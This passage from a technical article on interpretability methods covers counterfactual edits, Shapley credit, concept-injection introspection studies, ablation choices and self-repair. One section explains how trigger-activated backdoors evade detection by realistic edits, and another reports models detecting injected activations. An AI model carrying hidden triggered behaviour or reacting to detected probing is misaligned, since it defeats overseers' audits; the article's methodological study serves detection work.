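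Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for many explanations of AI decisions, partly because it stays closer to the data and partly because interventional counterfactuals require full knowledge of the equations, which researchers seldom have. The second reason doesn't apply to edits inside a neural network, because the network's weights specify the equations. A researcher can overwrite one activation and recompute everything after it exactly.

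### Near-perfect correlation and positivity

Real features rarely match perfectly. Suppose instead that a and b have a correlation of 0.99, with 1 and −1 equally common for each. They then differ in one out of 200 natural examples. The variance of a + b is 2(1 + 0.99) = 3.98, and the variance of a − b is 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02. The data therefore have 199 times as much variance along a + b as along a − b, the direction that separates the hypotheses.

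Natural data can now settle the question, but only with many examples in which the features differ. A single such example would be enough if one of the formulas were exactly right, but real hypotheses explain only part of a network's output, and the rest acts as noise. Setting a and b independently makes them differ in half of all runs, which is 100 times as often as in natural data. The rare natural cases may also be unusual in other ways. If most of them come from garbled text, for example, the garbling could be changing the output.

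In causal inference, this is a problem of positivity. To estimate the effect of a treatment from records, statisticians need every relevant kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors give a drug only to severely ill patients, their records can't show what it would do for mildly ill ones. For our features, the condition is:

P(b = y | a = x) > 0 for every x that occurs and every y we want to compare

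When the features always match, P(b = −1 | a = 1) is zero and positivity fails. At a correlation of 0.99, this probability is 0.005, so positivity barely holds. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments without regard to the patient's condition, and an edit to a network avoids it by setting b without regard to a.

The analogy has a weakness, because training may never have constrained what the network does at (1, −1). Suppose the true formula is:

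output = a − 2 × ReLU(|a − b| − 1)

When the features match, the second term is zero and the network outputs a. At (1, −1), the ReLU term equals 1 and the output is −1, as the hypothesis "output = b" predicts. A researcher who ran only this edit would choose the wrong hypothesis.

A more artificial edit would expose the mistake. At (−1, 1) the output is −3, which none of the three formulas predicts. A smaller edit, to (1, 0.5), also works, because the extra term is still zero and the output is 1, as "output = a" predicts. An edit can therefore break a correlation without taking the network far from its natural states. The dispute over subspace illusions, in which a successful edit works through directions the model doesn't normally use, is partly about how often trained networks contain such extra terms.

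### Dividing credit between correlated features

Researchers who explain models by their input features have had the same disagreement. Many of them use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Each player's share is the average rise in earnings when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could form. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. But most models can't run with features missing, so researchers have to substitute other values for them.

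Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compare two ways of doing this. Let S be the set of features present, x_S their values, and x′ another data point. Off-manifold values, also called interventional values, take the missing features from data points drawn without regard to the features present:

v_off(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_rest)], with x′ drawn from p(x′)

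On-manifold values use only data points that match the features present:

v_on(S) = E[f(x′)], with x′ drawn from p(x′ | x_S)

Suppose again that a and b always match, and that the model outputs a. We want to explain its output at (1, 1). Under both the interventional and on-manifold methods, the expected output is 0 when no features are present and 1 whenever a is present. The methods differ only when b alone is present. The interventional method draws a at random, so the expected output is 0. The on-manifold method draws a from examples in which b is 1, so a and the expected output are both 1.

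With the interventional method, feature a adds 1 whether it joins first or second, and feature b adds nothing. With the on-manifold method, whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives half the credit.

| Model | Interventional credit (a, b) | On-manifold credit (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| output = a | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| output = b | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| output = (a + b)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

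The on-manifold method gives b half the credit even when the model ignores b. Lowering the correlation to 0.99 barely helps, since the credits for the first model become 0.505 and 0.495.

Frye and colleagues nevertheless prefer on-manifold values, partly because the interventional method tests models on implausible inputs. In their example, replacing some of a handwritten digit's pixels with pixels from other digits produces an image that no longer looks like a digit. A model's output on such an image may be meaningless.

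They also measured the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the data points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features copied the opposite of that value. They trained a detector that identified the outliers perfectly, then checked whether the five reversed features received the five largest credits. The interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional method had combined features from different data points, which created new outliers and distorted the calculation.

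Their other reply is that interventional values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Suppose a is a person's sex and b is another feature that always matches it. Replacing "output = a" with "output = b" changes no prediction, but the interventional credit for sex falls from 1 to 0. Frye and colleagues produced a similar result with a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional credit for sex was zero. The two models' on-manifold credits were similar.

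*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes earlier work in which researchers could manipulate a model's interventional explanations by changing its behaviour only outside the data manifold.

These are good reasons for an auditor to use on-manifold values when checking whether decisions depend on information about sex, but weaker reasons for someone studying mechanisms. In the simple example, the model no longer uses a, and the interventional values show this. On-manifold values, like backtracking, cannot distinguish between two models that agree on the data.

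Another experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how closely on-manifold values follow the data. They trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's on-manifold values. Those values indicate which features carry information about the answer, which may not be the ones a particular model uses.

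### Concept injection

Some experiments require an artificial state. A language model might output "I am thinking about bread" because it has detected its own internal state, or because the conversation is about bread, which makes that sentence likely. The internal state and the text normally agree, so a researcher has to make them differ to find out which one the output depends on.

Lindsey (2026) used concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations while it read the question and replied. A reply counted as a success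 only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked that the vectors didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100. Only a narrow range of strengths was useful, because weak injections usually went unnoticed and strong ones could make the model ramble about the concept or write gibberish.

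In a second experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the vector for that word at positions before the forced word, the model was more likely to say it had meant it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer about what it meant therefore depends partly on its earlier activations. An ordinary conversation could hardly show this, because the model's plans and its words normally agree.

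Lindsey says the artificial setting is a limitation. Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so the results may not carry over to more natural conditions, and whatever mechanism detects the vectors must have developed for some other purpose.

Other groups repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemma 3 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a prompt that included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

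| Study | Model | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the concept named correctly | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, before assistant training | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
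| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, after assistant training, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | a Qwen 32B model | 0.3%, rising to 39.9% with the document | 0.6 points higher with the document |

Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one, so its 40% isn't evidence of detection. The large increase in the refusal row suggests that assistant training also teaches models to deny having internal states. That increase comes from an artificial edit, which removes the direction in activation space associated with refusing requests.

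### Noticing a thought or only an anomaly

A model could pass these tests without detecting anything if injection made it more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Injection raised the score for "yes" whatever the question, and the scores on the introspection question had a correlation of 0.999 with those on a factual question whose answer was no.

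The larger models are harder to explain this way. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. In Gemma, researchers took the difference between the vectors of two easily detected concepts, and for 23.3% of the pairs, both this difference and its reverse triggered detection. If a single direction were responsible for Gemma saying yes, reversing a vector that triggers detection should stop it from doing so.

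Even a model that really detects an injection might detect only that something is unusual, not which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen correctly identified the concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found that a model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, and 1.05 bits with better prompting (perfect identification would be about 3.2 bits). Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to say the concept's name, whether or not the model has recognised it.

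Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, observe that in Lindsey's design "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. This is the problem of a and b again. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but didn't edit its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. When the models could report an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

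Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it. An unusual prompt was enough to break the correlation in their experiment, so breaking one doesn't always require an artificial state.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions, kept the text the same, and asked the model which position had changed. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result. The test used concepts that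 had worked well in earlier trials, and with no injection the models still named a position 11% to 37% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also found two groups of attention heads, one that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position. Both groups respond to the same injection in a normal injected run, so the researchers combined outputs from two runs with injections at different positions, taking the first group's outputs from one run and the second group's from the other. The model usually named the position from the second group's run. No single injection would create that combination, and without it the two roles would be much harder to separate.

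Some models don't report injections. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found that their answers were no better than chance. In the two models for which he calibrated the strength of the edits, a simple classifier could still detect the edits from the activations, with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that injected states representing pain changed a model's behaviour, but the model didn't report them more often than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

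In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected vectors, and the best one detected 95.5% of them with no false positives. The models detected vectors made by other methods only if those vectors pointed in directions similar to the ones used in training.

These findings also create a problem for other artificial edits. If a model can detect that its activations are unusual, some of an edit's effect may be a reaction to the disturbance rather than to the information the researcher meant to change. Comparing the edit with others that disturb the network equally can help. Matching vector size may not be enough, because the same models that located injected concepts did worse than chance on random vectors of the same size.

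### Backdoors and other rare states

A realism score depends on the sampled inputs, and this matters most for backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the sample doesn't include the trigger, it also lacks the activations the trigger produces, so a rule that discards edits far from the sample may discard the ones that would reveal the backdoor.

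The network discussed earlier outputs a − 2 × ReLU(|a − b| − 1). Its extra term is a hidden pathway with no effect in normal use if no input makes a and b differ, but it is a backdoor if one secret phrase does. The networks in these two cases behave identically on all the sampled data, and no edit that keeps a equal to b can reveal the term in either of them. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted resemble backdoors in this respect.

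States can also be missing from a sample even if no one hid them. Very long conversations, uncommon languages and emergencies may produce activations that a researcher's dataset lacks. Safety researchers often care most about what a model does in unusual situations.

If an artificial edit makes a model misbehave, a researcher still has to find out whether any input would do the same. One way is to search for a prompt that brings the activations close to the edited state, then check whether it produces the same behaviour. If it does, the danger is real, although a gibberish prompt matters more for deliberate attacks than for ordinary use. A failed search is weaker evidence that no such prompt exists, because the search may have missed it.

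## The case for judging an edit by the claim it supports

Realistic edits can fail to separate correlated causes, and edits that do separate them can trigger computation the network never normally performs. A third view holds that no single standard of realism suits every experiment. Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim the researcher wants to support, so the same edit can be poor evidence for one claim and good evidence for another.

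### The behavioural null-space

Some changes to an activation make no difference to what the network does with it. For a single weight matrix W, these are the vectors v for which Wv = 0, since then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function ψ, such as all the layers after the edit, and any set X of activations. The behavioural null-space is:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

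This null-space need not be a linear space. Suppose ψ(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and X is the interval from 0 to 0.5. Adding 0.5 keeps the output at zero throughout X, but adding 1 doesn't. Whether an edit is in the null-space therefore depends on its size as well as its direction, and on X.

A change inside the null-space is harmless to a claim about ψ as a whole because it leaves the output the same, but it may still change the steps inside ψ. Suppose the next layer computes p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₂, and the output is p − q. The output always equals h₁, so every change to h₂ is in the null-space. When h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, p is 2 and q is 0. Adding 5 to h₂ changes p to 7 and q to 5, but the output is still 2.

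This edit does not undermine the claim that the output depends only on h₁. But a researcher who read p after the edit to learn its normal value on this input would record 7 instead of 2. Setting q to zero would now change the output from 2 to 7, although it would have had no effect before the edit.

Grant and colleagues also describe a harmless change to something the network does use. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of b, and b tends to be large when a is large. Copying a small positive b into a run with a large a creates a combination that never occurs, but the output stays the same. The edit is evidence that the size of b doesn't matter, which would be hard to show while a and b changed together.

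A researcher may also edit the null-space deliberately, to test whether it is null. Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without ranking some claims above others, because the list depends on the claim.

### Five ways to ablate a component

Ablation is a good test of this view, since researchers who remove the same component often get different results depending on what they put in its place.

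In zero ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros and lets the later layers recompute. This removes everything the component contributes, including anything it contributes equally on every input. Few components naturally output zeros, so the resulting state can be far from natural.

In mean ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into a fixed mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The mean is often closer than zero to the outputs the component naturally produces, though it may not be an output the component would naturally produce.

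Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The inserted value is natural, but it may conflict with the information about the current input in the rest of the network.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors of a few key tokens at the start of the network. Zhang and Nanda tested noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, that moves a vector about three times the typical distance between a token vector and the average one. Some information about the input survives, so Li and Janson classify noise as only a partial ablation.

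Optimal ablation inserts the constant that harms the network's predictions least. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

A small network with output a² + b shows how much the answers can differ. Component A produces a, which is 2 on half of all inputs and 4 on the rest. Component B produces b, which is always 12. The damage from an ablation is the average squared difference between the ablated and normal outputs.

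| Ablation | Question it answers | Damage from ablating A | Damage from ablating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component contributed nothing at all? | 136 | 144 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | How sensitive is the output to random disturbance here? | 43 | 1 |
| Mean | What if the component always gave its average value? | 37 | 0 |
| Resample | What if the component responded to some other input? | 72 | 0 |
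| Optimal | How well could the network do without the component's information about the input? | 36 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes B look more important than A, while mean, resample and optimal ablation give B no importance. Both results are valid, because the output depends on B's 12 but B carries no information about the input. The noise scores depend heavily on the noise level, and tripling it raises them to 603 and 9.

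Resampling A does twice as much damage as replacing it with the best constant (about 3.16), even though resampling uses only natural values and A never produces that constant. The constant is a compromise between the two kinds of input, whereas resampling inserts the wrong value half the time.

### Lost information and damage from the replacement

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never does more damage than any other method whose replacement is independent of the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs, and the best constant does no more damage than that average. Any damage another such method does beyond the optimum therefore comes from the value it inserts.

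On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, this extra damage was largest for zero ablation. For the median component, ablating with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as ablating with zeros. Most of the damage from a typical zero ablation therefore came from the zeros themselves rather than from the lost information.

The choice of ablation method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement values from the same sentence with different names. This keeps the inserted values consistent with the rest of the sentence but requires matching prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

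The best constant contains no information about the current input, but it isn't neutral, because gradient descent can build in information about the task as a whole, such as which outputs are common. Using it would also give component B a score of zero, which is wrong for someone who wants a list of every part the network needs.

### Noise and token replacement

In one test of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, Zhang and Nanda compared noise with realistic replacements on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". After corrupting the subject, they restored the original outputs of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately) at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced it with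 another subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Noise also gave a misleading result on the name-completion task. One head in the first layer helps the model by detecting repeated names, but it appeared to hurt performance in the noise experiments. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts early heads most because they read the noisy vectors directly. They don't dismiss all noise results. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

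Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs of prompts exist, because it keeps activations in distribution. But two realistic replacements can give different results. When they swapped the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three Name Movers, the heads that copy the answer. When they instead changed the names in the first clause to random ones, they found all three with almost every technique. The two replacements remove different information, so they identify heads that do different jobs. Since both are realistic, realism is not a reason to choose one replacement over the other.

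### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

Researchers often test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The name-completion circuit was originally reported to preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated this test with small variations.

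The original test used mean ablation on whole components. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablation followed the token positions the circuit specifies. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Resampling also lowered them, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a higher figure than calculating one percentage from the averages. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

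Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct circuit was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Like component B, it seems essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling. An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms had found them imperfect. It had judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, although they searched with resampling or approximations to it. Miller and colleagues adapted the two algorithms that searched for whole components to search for connections instead, and all three then scored perfectly against the resampling circuit.

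Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They suggest zero ablation for studying how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation for studying how it predicts which of the names it will be.

This explains why zero ablation and resampling disagree, but not everything else that Miller and colleagues found. For example, the circuit's score also rose when they calculated the mean over more sentences. The number of sentences is a measurement choice and isn't part of the claim about the network, so a researcher can't use the claim to justify the difference in scores.

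### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

More recent work shows that the choice of replacement matters much more for some claims than others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each prediction. He then either removed those components or kept them and replaced everything else.

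| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the components changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keeping only the components preserves the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement values barely affects the removal test, but it changes the result of keeping only the circuit by a factor of eleven. Keeping only the circuit means replacing almost the whole network, so the inserted values make up most of its state. Oskin found that most of what the model writes to its internal state lowers the predicted token's score. Replacing those values with zeros removes this effect, so the token can score even higher than in the intact model.

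Oskin therefore regards the replacement that does the least damage as the most flattering, while Li and Janson regard it as the fairest. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Li and Janson compare the network's predictions with the original ones, so an inflated score for the right token counts as damage, whereas Oskin checks only whether the same token comes first. Their results also support different claims, since a circuit can contain the information needed to choose a token but fail to outweigh opposing contributions from the rest of the network.

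The same point applies to Oskin's finding that eight components can be enough to produce a prediction. He set every other component at the token's position to zero, so the result supports a control claim about a network without the components that usually oppose the prediction. It doesn't show that the other components play no part in ordinary runs.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that two groups of components kept the same roles in GPT-2 small's factual recall under zero and mean ablation, though the effects differed in size. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean-ablating either a set of reasoning heads or a comparison set reduced a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the two sets. The study therefore treats large zero-ablation effects only as evidence that a model needs the heads when their output is removed completely.

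### Self-repair

Later components often compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three main Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight other heads, the backup Name Movers, raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their ordinary outputs shrank the gap by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

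A formula shows how a backup can hide:

output = p + ReLU(1 − p)

The main component p is normally 1, so the backup term is zero. If we set p to zero, the backup becomes 1 and the output doesn't change. Removing only the backup has no effect either. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the output to zero. Gong and colleagues prove that in some networks, no score based on one component at a time in the intact network can distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

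To find the backup heads, each head is ablated twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and the heads are ranked by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to disruption in general.

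Some self-repair has a simpler cause, a step called LayerNorm that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads it. Suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the longer contribution to 0.8. If we remove the shorter one, the longer one is rescaled to 1 instead, which is 25% larger. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits Rushing and Nanda with showing that this effect accounts for part of self-repair. It doesn't explain most of the growth in the backup Name Movers, which kept about 80% of that growth when Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its ordinary values.

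Networks can also compensate for a removed component by weakening the components that counteract it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from a small language model, Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

Self-repair isn't universal, however. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, found that performance often dropped when a layer was missing but recovered in later layers. In one model, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically didn't recover when an early layer was missing.

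A null effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Another component may have taken over, or the relevant information may be spread across many components. The replacement may also have preserved the part that matters, as mean ablation does with component B. At most, a null effect shows that the network can do the task without the component. GPT-2 small normally relies on its three main Name Movers, yet removing all of them reduced the gap between the names by only 11%.

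More realistic replacements may trigger less self-repair. In Redwood Research's hypothetical example of a model trained with dropout, setting a module to zero activates a backup, but resampling doesn't. Someone looking for backups, though, wants to trigger them. Holding the backups at their ordinary outputs while the main heads are missing creates a combination the network would never produce, but this edit showed that the backups were responsible for part of the repair.

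### When an unrealistic ablation is still informative

The simplest case is a claim about the altered network itself. An engineer who plans to delete some heads to shrink a model wants to know how it behaves with zeros in their place, and zero ablation creates exactly that state. Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups take over is also a claim about an altered network. It doesn't show what the backups do in ordinary runs, where a separate measurement put the backups' contribution at 0.57.

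A small effect can be informative even when the replacement is unnatural. Li and Janson prove that zero ablation does at least as much damage as ablation with the best constant, so if zeros do little harm, the component's information can be removed with little harm. A large effect doesn't similarly show that losing the information is harmful, since for the median component almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeros could be avoided by using the best constant instead.

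This argument has two limits. Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a component shows only that the network can work without it. The argument also doesn't apply when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. Oskin found that replacing the rest with zeros can make the circuit look better than it is.

A result is also more trustworthy when different replacements produce it, since several unnatural states are unlikely to mislead in the same way. Oskin's removal test passes this check, but his test of keeping only the circuit fails it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the check by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. However, the methods must not share a limitation that could produce the same wrong result. Mean ablation and resampling both make component B look unimportant, but only because neither removes its constant output.

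*Every Ablation Is a Dose* places zero ablation, mean ablation and the range of natural activations on a common scale, so a reader can see how far each replacement falls outside that range.

Researchers can also compare an ablation with an equally large disturbance unrelated to what the component computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in a vision model and found that self-repair depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the change. Gong and colleagues' matched sets of heads served the same purpose. Such a control rules out general disruption as the explanation, but not a hidden pathway that responds to that particular edit.

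### Stating the assumptions

If the standard of realism depends on the claim, readers need to know what the claim is. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims about a network's internals should state the assumptions behind those claims. For activation patching, one assumption is that the proposed circuit contains all the relevant pathways, and another is that the edit doesn't activate dormant ones.

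Under their protocol, the abstract would state whether a claim is causal and how the experiment supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterevidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Their slogan is "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score for an edit doesn't establish the assumptions needed to interpret that score.

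Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so to some degree. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and only one person coded it. A survey of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new sections with boilerplate.

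Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes making the claim more exact by defining each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of edits. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped activations between images in both the original and the reduced network. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, so neither figure is informative without the swap rate.

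The method also provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check their results repeatedly, and it corrects for picking the best of several candidates. But for patching, it limits each score to between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scored tens of thousands of percent, as some did for Miller and colleagues, would count as a perfect recovery. Asiaee also says that the method can't establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

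### Fixing the claim in advance

A serious objection to judging edits by the claims they support is that a researcher can rescue almost any result by changing the claim. Suppose a researcher sets component B to zero, measures damage of 144, and concludes that B carries information about which input the network received. A colleague then resamples B and finds no effect. The first researcher replies that they only claimed that the output needs B. The output does need B, but that is a different claim, and the experiment never supported the original one.

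The choice of ablation creates a similar problem. A researcher who tries five methods and reports the one with the clearest result can usually find a question which that result answers. *Thinking Sparks!* reports its weak results from mean ablation and interprets its zero-ablation results narrowly, but a reader still can't tell whether the test was originally meant to support that narrow claim.

Researchers should record the claim, the replacement, the inputs and the output measure before running the experiment, along with the result that would count against the claim. Lin and Liu's protocol doesn't require this, so researchers could list their assumptions after seeing the results. Asiaee's basic guarantees do require researchers to specify the target beforehand. Exploratory work can't always meet this standard, because researchers often ablate a component to find out what it does. They can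 still treat the finding as a hypothesis and test it on new inputs.

Fixing the claim doesn't ensure that the ablation suits it. A researcher could commit in advance to using zero ablation to find out whether B helps the network tell inputs apart, and the damage of 144 would still measure something else.

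## Which hypotheses realistic edits cannot tell apart

The argument for artificial edits is that realistic ones leave some hypotheses untestable. The correlated features a and b were an extreme example, since they never differ on natural data. Kadu and colleagues give a general method for working out what a set of edits can't test. Their method uses only the internal states the edits produce, so a researcher can apply it before looking at any outputs.

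### The hypothesis class and the blind space

The blind space depends on the reachable set, R, and on the hypothesis class, F, which contains every formula for the output that the researcher is willing to consider, such as all polynomials of degree 3 or less. The researcher has to limit the class somehow, because endlessly many functions agree on any finite set of states and differ elsewhere. In symbols:

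N(R, F) = {h in F : h(z) = 0 for every state z in R}

Two hypotheses f and g are indistinguishable exactly when f − g lies in this space. Two mechanisms that produce the same output at every state count as one hypothesis here, even if they reach it by different steps.

Discarding unrealistic edits either enlarges the blind space or leaves it unchanged, because a difference that is zero everywhere on R is also zero on any smaller set. The effect depends on which hypotheses are still under consideration. For example, if every hypothesis is a straight-line formula in one variable, two states are enough to tell any pair apart, and discarding a hundred others only loses some protection against noise.

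### Patching one component at a time

Most patching experiments change one component per run. In the first section's example, B always computes twice A's output plus one, and the unedited run gives a = 1 and b = 3. If we overwrite A with 4 and let B recompute, we reach (a, b) = (4, 9). If we overwrite B with 5, A stays at 1 and we reach (1, 5). Whatever values we insert, editing one component per run only reaches states on the lines b = 2a + 1 and a = 1.

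The product (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1) is zero at every state we can reach, because one of its factors is zero on each line. Adding it to a hypothesis therefore changes none of the predictions we can check.

| Edit | State (a, b) | a + b | a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| Overwrite B with 5 | (1, 5) | 6 | 6 |
| Overwrite A with 4, let B recompute | (4, 9) | 13 | 13 |
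| Overwrite A with 4, hold B at 3 | (4, 3) | 7 | −11 |
| Overwrite A with 4 and B with 5 | (4, 5) | 9 | −3 |

Under the first formula, moving B from 3 to 5 always adds 2 to the output. Under the second, it adds 2 when A has its ordinary value and 8 when A is changed to 4. The difference matters in circuit analysis because researchers often measure a head's effect by patching it alone, then use that number to describe its part in the whole circuit. This assumes that the effect stays the same when other heads change, which they can't test by patching one head alone.

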